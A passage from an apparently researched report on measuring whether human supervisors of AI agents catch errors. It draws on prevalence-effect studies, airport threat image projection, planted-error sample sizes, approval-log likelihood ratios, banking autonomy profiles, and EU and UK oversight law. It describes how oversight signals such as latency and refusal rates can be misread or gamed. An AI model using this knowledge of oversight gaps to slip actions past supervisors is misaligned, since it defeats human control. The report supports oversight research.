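Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. These times include work done after finding the defect, so the difference could be a result of detection rather than evidence that longer inspection finds more errors. For example, someone who notices the defect after inspecting the code for 5.8 minutes and then spends five minutes on a repair and a new test also takes 10.8 minutes.

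Both effects are probably at work. It takes time to think of a charge with an equal refund and try it out, so a person who hands in the code after two minutes has had little chance to do so. Researchers could measure this effect separately by recording when each person first reports a problem and comparing only the time before then. A stronger test would be to assign people at random to a minimum inspection time and see whether they catch more errors.

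Pauses in typing raise the same difficulty. People spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they did not resolve it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people were reading and thinking during the pauses, but people may also have been waiting for the agent to finish a repair.

The experiment with students offers a cleaner measure of time, because Hutchison and colleagues timed only how long students took to first react to a suggestion, not how long they spent on repairs. Students with longer average reaction times failed fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 people, only borderline statistically significant. A single line of code needs little study, so time may matter more for larger pieces of work.

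Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked tracked success somewhat better than their confidence did. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the one they resolved. They gave these ratings after the task, though, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had checked more thoroughly.

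Body sensors gave almost no information about whether participants succeeded. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and across all tasks they made fewer eye movements per minute when they succeeded. This difference disappeared among the 16 people who had one success and one failure, though they paused on new points more often when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish success from failure.

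Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often people resolved a silent defect after an obvious failure. People resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that the effect fades after a single success.

Fading alertness explains only part of the pattern. People who had not yet seen a visible failure in the round resolved about 40% of silent defects. If alertness had only faded, the second group should have resolved about the same share, or four of 11, but it resolved far fewer. That group had only six people, so who they were and which tasks they got could explain much of the gap. A larger experiment should come before any decision to schedule checks around recent failures.

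### Why people miss rare errors

Four of the six tasks in that study started with faulty code. In everyday work, a supervisor may see hundreds of sound actions for each harmful one. Decades of research on visual search suggest that this rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of the harmful actions, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, having people look for a tool in pictures of everyday objects. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Fleck and Mitroff's average rates.

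| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d' | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Misses tripled as tools became rarer, but sensitivity hardly changed. People had become less willing to report a tool. This is partly sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, then by the formula for β given earlier, people should require 49 times as much evidence to report a tool at a base rate of 2% as at 50%. But the shift becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb or a deleted database.

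Fleck and Mitroff then let another group correct their previous answer by pressing a key. This group missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools at the three levels, so rarity had little effect on their final answers. Many had noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. A supervisor could likewise click "approve" and realise the mistake a second later, and a short delay before the command runs would give them time to take it back. But in later experiments with harder searches, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

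The low-prevalence effect has been found in many settings. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists replications with road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers were not reliably less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that selective publication of the most striking results somewhat inflates the average.

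People miss extremely rare targets even more often. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players look for forbidden items in simulated luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the most serious errors a supervisor needs to catch are also likely to be rare and unfamiliar.

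When nearly every case contains a target, people instead raise more false alarms. The security writer Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study that found this in searches of simulated baggage where 98% of the bags held a target.

A test with many errors will therefore tend to overstate the share a supervisor catches at work. In the approval-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and people with the basic prompt refused 45% of them. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session and refused 13.6% of them. The two studies also differed in their people, commands and prompts, so we can't attribute the whole gap to rarity, but its direction is consistent with the prevalence effect.

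### Planted weapons in airport luggage

Airports have planted errors in real work for more than two decades. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US aviation regulator was about to introduce a system that showed security officers fictional weapons at random. According to Schwaninger and Wales, the principle is older than airport screening, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent was discussing it in 1964 for radar operators and factory inspectors.

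The system, threat image projection, works in four steps:

1. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag.
2. The officer presses a button if they suspect a forbidden item.
3. The software immediately reveals whether it had planted one, and records a hit or a miss.
4. If it had, the officer inspects the same bag again without the planted image.

An approval prompt could work in much the same way. After the supervisor answered a planted request, the software would reveal the test and then show the agent's real request, which would still need a decision, just as the real bag does.

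In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items past the same officers. Officers who caught more planted images also caught more of the smuggled items, so the planted images were a valid measure of how well officers detect real forbidden items.

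Officers found 79% of the smuggled items, which was lower than their score on planted images, so the planted images were an imperfect measure of detection. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which officers thought that about a third of such images looked unrealistic, and an officer can learn to spot a badly inserted gun without getting better at spotting guns. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. Scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether officers had improved or had come to recognise the images. People supervising AI agents could likewise come to recognise a small library of planted dangerous commands, especially if colleagues talk about them.

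The airport data also lack a usable false-alarm rate. Officers reject many bags for good reasons other than weapons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. People also refuse an agent's requests for various reasons, so a company that wants a false-alarm rate has to ask them why they refused or have an expert review the refusals.

### How many planted errors it takes to judge one person

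A supervisor who catches one planted error out of one has a detection rate of 100%, which means very little. The number of planted errors, n, needed for a given precision is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the true detection rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a true rate of 50% and a margin of ten percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96

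A supervisor who catches half of all errors on average will usually catch between 40% and 60% of 96 planted ones. Narrowing that margin from ten points to five takes about 384 planted errors, four times as many. A true rate of 50% requires the most planted errors. If the true rate is 80%, about 61 are enough for the ten-point margin.

The time this takes depends on how often the tester plants an error. The table assumes that a supervisor answers 100 prompts a day.

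| Share of prompts that are planted | Prompts needed for 96 planted errors | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,600 | 96 |
| 2.9%, as at the airport | About 3,300 | 33 |
| 10% | 960 | About 10 |

Comparing two supervisors takes more planted errors than measuring one. If one catches 60% of errors and the other 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 planted errors per supervisor for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is real. Even a supervisor who catches all 20 planted errors in a test could have a true detection rate as low as 86%.

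Buser and colleagues asked how many planted images it takes to rank officers consistently, which depends on how much the officers differ. They measured consistency by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. On average, reaching 0.7 took 125 planted images per officer in six months, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. The numbers grew as scores approached 100%, because officers who all catch nearly everything are hard to rank. In the last six months, no officer saw enough images for a reliability of 0.9.

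By these calculations, testing ten developers on ten planted errors each gives a fair estimate for the team, with a margin of about ten percentage points if the developers are similar, but almost no basis for praising or retraining any one of them. The planted errors also have to cover the range of errors that matter. If people catch 75% of one kind and 8% of another, as they did in the Python tasks, a person's score of 50% may depend more on the mix of errors the tester chose than on the person's ability to find them.

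### What frequent planting changes

Planting more errors shortens the test but also makes errors more common, which changes how people respond. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is harmful and a company plants another 29 per thousand. Supervisors now see a harmful-looking request about once in 33 prompts, and 29 out of 30 of those are tests. The prevalence effect predicts that they will refuse more readily. The company would then be measuring how well its staff perform under frequent testing, which is likely to be better than how they performed before the testing began.

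This side effect is useful if the aim is to catch more real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary pictures. Students found more of these Ts when the search also included 50 planted pictures that all contained a T, and they were told after each planted picture whether they had found it.

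The benefit did not extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted picture contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. A third experiment tracked students' eyes. With planted pictures, they found 76% of the targets instead of 68%, but they inspected about as many shapes as before. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result of the second experiment. Staff at a company that plants only deletion commands might therefore learn to look for deletions and miss a command that sends customer records to an outside address.

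More hits can also come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe tested whether planted images could improve breast cancer screening, using simple shapes and volunteers instead of mammograms and radiologists. Planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with the more realistic shapes, people caught more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as under the existing system of two readers per image. In the other experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image held no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without planted targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, false alarms stayed very rare, perhaps because a T is easy to identify once someone looks straight at it.

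Occasional bursts of planted errors are no substitute for steady planting. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect of a block with many targets wears off within a few dozen cases. Feedback after every ordinary decision may make people miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards missing rare targets when they learned after each case whether they had been right, presumably because they nearly always learned that there had been nothing to find.

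Frequent planting can also distort trust in the agent. If the agent's real error rate is 1% and testers add another 3%, a supervisor who can't tell planted errors from real ones will think it errs four times as often as it does, and may spend time on checks that its true reliability doesn't justify. Telling supervisors after each test that the error was planted corrects this impression but can give them false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no planted image. Similarly, supervisors who learn that nearly every alarming request is a test may approve a real one because they assume the software will block it.

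Planted errors can also damage people's trust in whoever runs the tests. Hutchison and colleagues hid their planted suggestions from the students, with an ethics board's approval, because a warning would have defeated the purpose. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted images because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Airport officers know that the system tests them but not when. The same approach would suit companies, because an employee who discovers secret tests after months of work may treat every strange request from an agent as a trick by the employer.

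## Whether behaviour can stand in for oversight quality

Planting errors in an agent's work directly measures whether supervisors catch them, but a company needs dozens of planted errors per person and must stop each one from doing harm. The company's software already logs what supervisors approve, refuse and interrupt, so this data takes almost no extra work to collect. Using the log as a substitute assumes that a supervisor who checks often, refuses some requests and takes time over decisions is also catching errors.

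### Four premises

The argument for using the log in this way has four premises:

1. The log reflects what people really inspect.
2. People who inspect more catch more errors.
3. This relation holds across people, tasks and agents, and whether errors are common or rare.
4. It survives once supervisors know that someone judges them by the log.

If all four premises are true, a company can rank its supervisors by their logs without using planted errors. An auditor deciding which approvals to re-examine first needs only the first two premises to be roughly true, and only for one team and one kind of work.

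The experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, contain evidence for and against the first premise. In one, the operators who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally opened few of the relevant readings, but in two others, more than half of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. The log can still set an upper limit on what a supervisor read, since nobody can read a file they never opened, but only if it covers every place where the supervisor can read the work. The developer in the invented session read 30 lines of code in a separate editor, which the log did not record.

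The AutoCAMS results support the second premise, because operators who had seen the aid fail early opened more of the necessary readings than the others and accepted fewer wrong diagnoses. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is evidence against it, because people judging a web agent's answers spent about as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught. This may be because more inspection helps only if people inspect the right things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people nearly always did some extra checking, but they often failed to check a risk specific to the task. A log of which risks people checked would probably predict error detection better than a log of how long they spent, although someone would first have to list the risks.

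The third premise has some support across people. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made them significantly less accurate, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. This suggests that people share a weakness, but that is not enough to establish the premise. The evidence against it is stronger. Detection varied widely between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, and people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed a much larger share of the targets when targets became rare. Two supervisors with identical logs could therefore have very different detection rates. The best reply is to compare people only with their own record on similar work. In AutoCAMS, for example, people who caught the wrong diagnosis had slowed from their usual pace.

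Airport screening provides the best support for the fourth premise. Officers knew about the planted images, yet their scores still reflected how well they caught real smuggled items, although some officers may have learned to recognise the images. Those scores count errors caught, which are hard to fake, whereas a supervisor can open files and take a long time to approve an action without reading anything. A company can make faking these behaviours less tempting by using them only to choose what to re-examine, so that supervisors gain nothing from it.

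### What a four-second approval rules out

A log can rule out careful inspection much more firmly than it can confirm it. Suppose an agent proposes a change of 200 lines, and the supervisor approves it four seconds after the prompt appears. If each line contains eight words or symbols, there are 1,600 to read. Even at 1,000 a minute, far faster than most people read ordinary prose, that would take 96 seconds. In those four seconds, the supervisor could have read at most about eight lines, or 4% of the change.

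If a supervisor responds to a prompt faster than anyone could read the evidence, they did not read all of it after the prompt appeared. A longer latency doesn't show whether they read it all, because the recorded time includes any time they spent on something else. A supervisor who approved a change after 40 minutes might have read it several times or gone to lunch.

Even a short latency supports only limited conclusions. The supervisor may have read the code earlier, while the agent was writing it, or may not have needed to read all of it. If 195 of the lines only rename a variable and the display highlights the other five, four seconds could almost be enough. And a change that nobody read may still be correct.

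Even when every approval took a long time, an analyst can sometimes show from a whole day's totals that a supervisor didn't read every line in the review window. Suppose a supervisor approves 25 changes of this size, each after at least ten minutes. Reading all 5,000 lines would take 40 minutes at 1,000 words a minute. If the review window was in the foreground for only 15 minutes that day, the supervisor read at most 15/40 of the lines there, or about 38%.

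### How much a quick approval should change an auditor's mind

A quick approval may show that the supervisor did not read the code, but an auditor also wants to know how likely it is that an error got through. That depends on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of missed errors approved quickly / share of sound changes approved quickly

Multiplying the odds of a missed error by this ratio gives the odds after learning that the approval was quick. This table uses invented counts for a team that has approved 1,000 changes, 40 of which contain an error the supervisor missed.

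| | Missed error | Sound change | Chance of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in under 10 seconds | 24 | 288 | 7.7% |
| Approved more slowly | 16 | 672 | 2.3% |
| All approved changes | 40 | 960 | 4.0% |

Supervisors quickly approved 60% of the changes with missed errors (24 of 40) and 30% of the sound changes (288 of 960), a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds that a change contains a missed error are therefore 1:24 overall and 1:12 if it was approved quickly, which is a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%.

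An auditor who re-examined 100 quickly approved changes would find about eight missed errors, compared with four in a random sample of the same size. This makes quick approval a useful guide to what to audit, but very poor grounds for disciplining anyone, because 288 of the 312 quick approvals were of sound work. An auditor who looked only at quick approvals would also never find 16 of the 40 missed errors, which were in changes approved more slowly.

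The ratio can also be less than 1. People tend to approve simple changes quickly, and these probably contain fewer errors. If supervisors approved 20% of the missed errors quickly, but 40% of the sound changes, the ratio would be 0.5, and a quick approval would lower the estimated chance of a missed error from 4% to 2%. This could easily happen in practice. With the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people accepted right answers slightly faster than wrong ones, so quick acceptance was, if anything, a weak sign that the answer was right. Comparing only changes of similar size and difficulty would remove part of this effect.

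Several warning signs together may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a quick approval, a review without comments and an unopened file each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If the signs were independent among both faulty and sound changes, the ratios would multiply to 8 and raise the chance of a missed error to 25%. But a person who approves without reading produces all three. If the signs always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the chance stays at 7.7%, the same as with one sign.

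A company can learn its own likelihood ratio only by planting errors or re-examining approved work. With 40 missed errors, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 even if the 30% figure were exact. The behavioural measure is easy to collect, but it becomes informative only after a period of labour-intensive testing, which the company may have to repeat when it changes the agent or the work.

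### Recording measures together

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people can change how much evidence they require before deciding while measures of their accuracy and their agreement with an AI system stay the same. The measures in supervisors' logs have similar gaps, and a second record can fill some of them.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show | What to record beside it |
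|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | Which work nobody opened | Whether people understood what they opened | The risk of each item, how people chose what to open, and reviews done in other programs |
| Approval rate | That someone approves everything, or has begun to approve more | Whether the refused actions were the harmful ones | The rate for each type of action, reasons for refusals, and errors found by re-examining approved work |
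| Interruption rate | That someone was following the agent at those moments | Whether few interruptions mean few errors or little attention | The reason for each interruption, the number of actions, and the harm already done |
| Latency | That a full reading was impossible in the time | That a long wait involved any reading | The size of the change, the time the window was in front, and the time between answers |
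| Comments | That a reviewer noticed a particular defect | Whether a reviewer without comments found nothing or read nothing | Whether the comment led to a correction, and later repairs to approved work |

Later repairs to code are especially useful because they reveal errors the reviewer missed. However, they take time to appear, and a count of them misses errors in faulty code that stays in use unnoticed. For irreversible actions, such as payments, a company would need records of complaints or losses instead.

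### Proposals for testing supervision

Banks could soon use such measures to judge how much autonomy an agent really has. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for every agent a financial institution deploys. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the project. The profile, a working draft from September, states how autonomous an agent is, where it works, what it may do and which controls contain it, with evidence for each claim.

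The draft has five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. For example, a loan agent might check an applicant's credit and income but pause for approval before each change to the bank's records. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

A bank could not claim T2 merely because its software demands approval. If the logs showed that people consistently approved by reflex, the agent would count as T3, whatever its settings. To support a claim of T2, the bank would supply:

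- approval latency, and the rates at which reviewers edit and reject proposals
- evidence that prompts display the affected resource and the consequences of the action
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- results of habituation tests, in which the bank plants materially wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect and counts how many the reviewers catch.

At T3, the bank would instead test what happens when the agent asks for help. It would measure how long a person takes to acknowledge the request and how long they take to gain competent control, and record what the agent does in the meantime. It would measure the two times separately because a person can acknowledge a request in seconds but need several minutes to understand it.

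Under this proposal, reflexive approval changes the agent's classification, and the bank has to show that its other controls are adequate. This is a better response than telling reviewers to slow down. But Hsu and colleagues also expect genuine reviewers to take time and sometimes edit or reject a proposal, and that expectation would be unfair to a team with a very reliable agent. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of approving 200 in a row. A perfect reviewer and a careless one could have much the same latency and rejection rates, so the bank would have to use the habituation tests and sampled reviews to tell them apart.

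Hsu and colleagues set no thresholds for these measures and say that thresholds need field testing. Their open questions include which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review, and whether complacency tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also note that an outside assessor would still need the bank's own logs to tell real approval from reflexive approval, because the difference depends on how people behave in that workplace.

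Companies could also audit long unbroken runs of approvals, but they would have to choose the length carefully. A supervisor who refuses 3% of prompts at random has only a 5% chance of approving any given 100 in a row. But over 10,000 prompts, that supervisor's longest run will typically be about 200, so an alarm set at 100 would eventually go off for everyone. A long run is a sensible place to sample approvals for re-examination. If an expert re-examines 100 randomly chosen approvals from the run and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the approvals in the run were wrong.

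Langer and colleagues, in their signal-detection account, define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system. They apply the idea to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the same framework to describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. A supervisor can fail at this because of poor attention, motivation or training. On this account, a company needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to judge its oversight, and the log contains neither.

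Testing supervisors with planted errors is harder for unfairness than for plain mistakes. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs are errors. A refused loan may also look reasonable by itself and seem unfair only when compared with decisions on similar applicants, so planting a single unfair refusal would not test whether a supervisor could notice the pattern.

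### What the law requires

European law requires effective oversight of some AI systems but does not specify how many errors a supervisor must catch. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system's supplier must enable supervisors to understand what it can and cannot do, detect malfunctions and interpret its outputs correctly. Supervisors must also be able to override the system, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

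The article sets no minimum reading time, sampling rate or detection rate. Its one numerical rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Two people who each catch half of the false identifications would together catch 75% if their misses were independent, but only half if they always missed the same ones.

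These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Coverage depends on the system's purpose, so the rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that edits a company's web pages.

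Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if it conforms to the EU's harmonised standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development.

It matters whether those standards require evidence that supervisors catch errors, because a checklist might cover only whether supervisors are trained and have a stop button. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company could always justify its choice in hindsight. They suggest starting with a checklist and, if the result is unclear, testing whether supervisors notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Each system update or change of staff could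 alter the result, and how often to repeat the test is unsettled.

Data-protection law already requires companies to establish whether a person really took part in a decision. In the UK, a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, and extra safeguards apply if it has significant effects on someone. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that for involvement to be meaningful, the person must be able to change the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to do so. *Automated decision making*, a summary of the ICO's draft guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that the person must take the relevant data into account.

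The regulator describes a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's score as red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats these rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though the manager could read every candidate's answers.

An average review time would hide this. Suppose the manager spends six minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones. The average is 74 seconds per candidate, which might seem careful even though 80% of the candidates, including everyone the manager rejected on sight, got three seconds. An employer would have to report times separately for acceptances and rejections to discover the problem.

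Regulators also look at how often people disagree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) noted existing advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. ICO's more recent *Human review* tells organisations to log every override with the reason for it, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. This is similar to planting errors, and it can distinguish a reviewer who agrees because the system is right from one who agrees with everything.

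A witness told Canada's parliament about decisions that people review for "three to five seconds", and called the practice "quasi-automation" (openparliament.ca). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the same term, and recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its suggestions. Hsu and colleagues propose much the same for an agent whose reviewers approve by reflex.

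### Gaming, surveillance and blame

People whose pay or job depends on a measure have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. A supervisor can leave a prompt on the screen while reading e-mail, open and scroll through every file, and add a vague comment to each review. If an employer required at least 30 seconds per approval, a supervisor who used to click through 100 prompts a day in five seconds each would spend about 42 more minutes on them without reading any more. The log would also no longer contain very short latencies, which are its strongest evidence that a supervisor didn't read a prompt.

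A target for refusals would do more harm, because supervisors could meet it by refusing sound actions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts a refusal as a false alarm if the action breaks no written rule. A supervisor who still has doubts should raise them with the person responsible for the decision. A log with only "approve" and "refuse" would omit these doubts, so an employer that wanted good judgement would need to record them too.

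Organisations can game the measures too. A bank that needed a higher rejection rate could let its agent make proposals that reviewers were certain to reject. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Employers can also misclassify their tools by mistake. The ICO found that most employers believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, although the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make decisions automatically.

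More informative logs would also mean closer surveillance of workers. To separate reading from waiting, an employer would have to record which window is in front, or even track the supervisor's eyes. The same data would show every break and every period of slow work. This might bring little benefit, since eye and heart measurements in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost useless for telling who had succeeded. Hsu and colleagues say that measures based on approval logs need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. One such safeguard would be to report results only for whole teams. This would also suit most companies, which could manage only a small number of planted errors.

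Individual scores can also lead to supervisors being blamed for conditions their employer created. Suppose a supervisor has two hours a day to answer 300 prompts, or 24 seconds each. If a careful reading takes a minute, they can read at most 120 prompts properly, or 40%. Even a conscientious supervisor would log many hasty approvals unless they had fewer prompts or more time.

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that almost the whole burden now falls on users, while agent software gives them almost none of the tools they need. The Dutch data-protection authority warned that time pressure and unclear interfaces can significantly affect decisions, according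 to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

A low detection rate is therefore not enough to explain why supervisors miss errors. Langer and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), distinguish between technical factors (such as the system's explanations), the supervisor's skills, and working conditions. An employer could test these separately, for instance by giving the same supervisors the same kinds of planted errors with a lighter caseload or a clearer display. If they then caught many more errors, retraining them would have been the wrong remedy.

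Supervisors may also recognise an error and approve it anyway. EDPS notes that operators may be afraid to override a system in case its recommendation later proves correct. The log would record an ordinary approval, and a test with planted errors would record a miss. An employer could find such cases by asking supervisors in confidence, after some decisions, how likely they thought the action was to be wrong. Those who had noticed the error but felt unable to refuse would need more authority rather than a clearer display.
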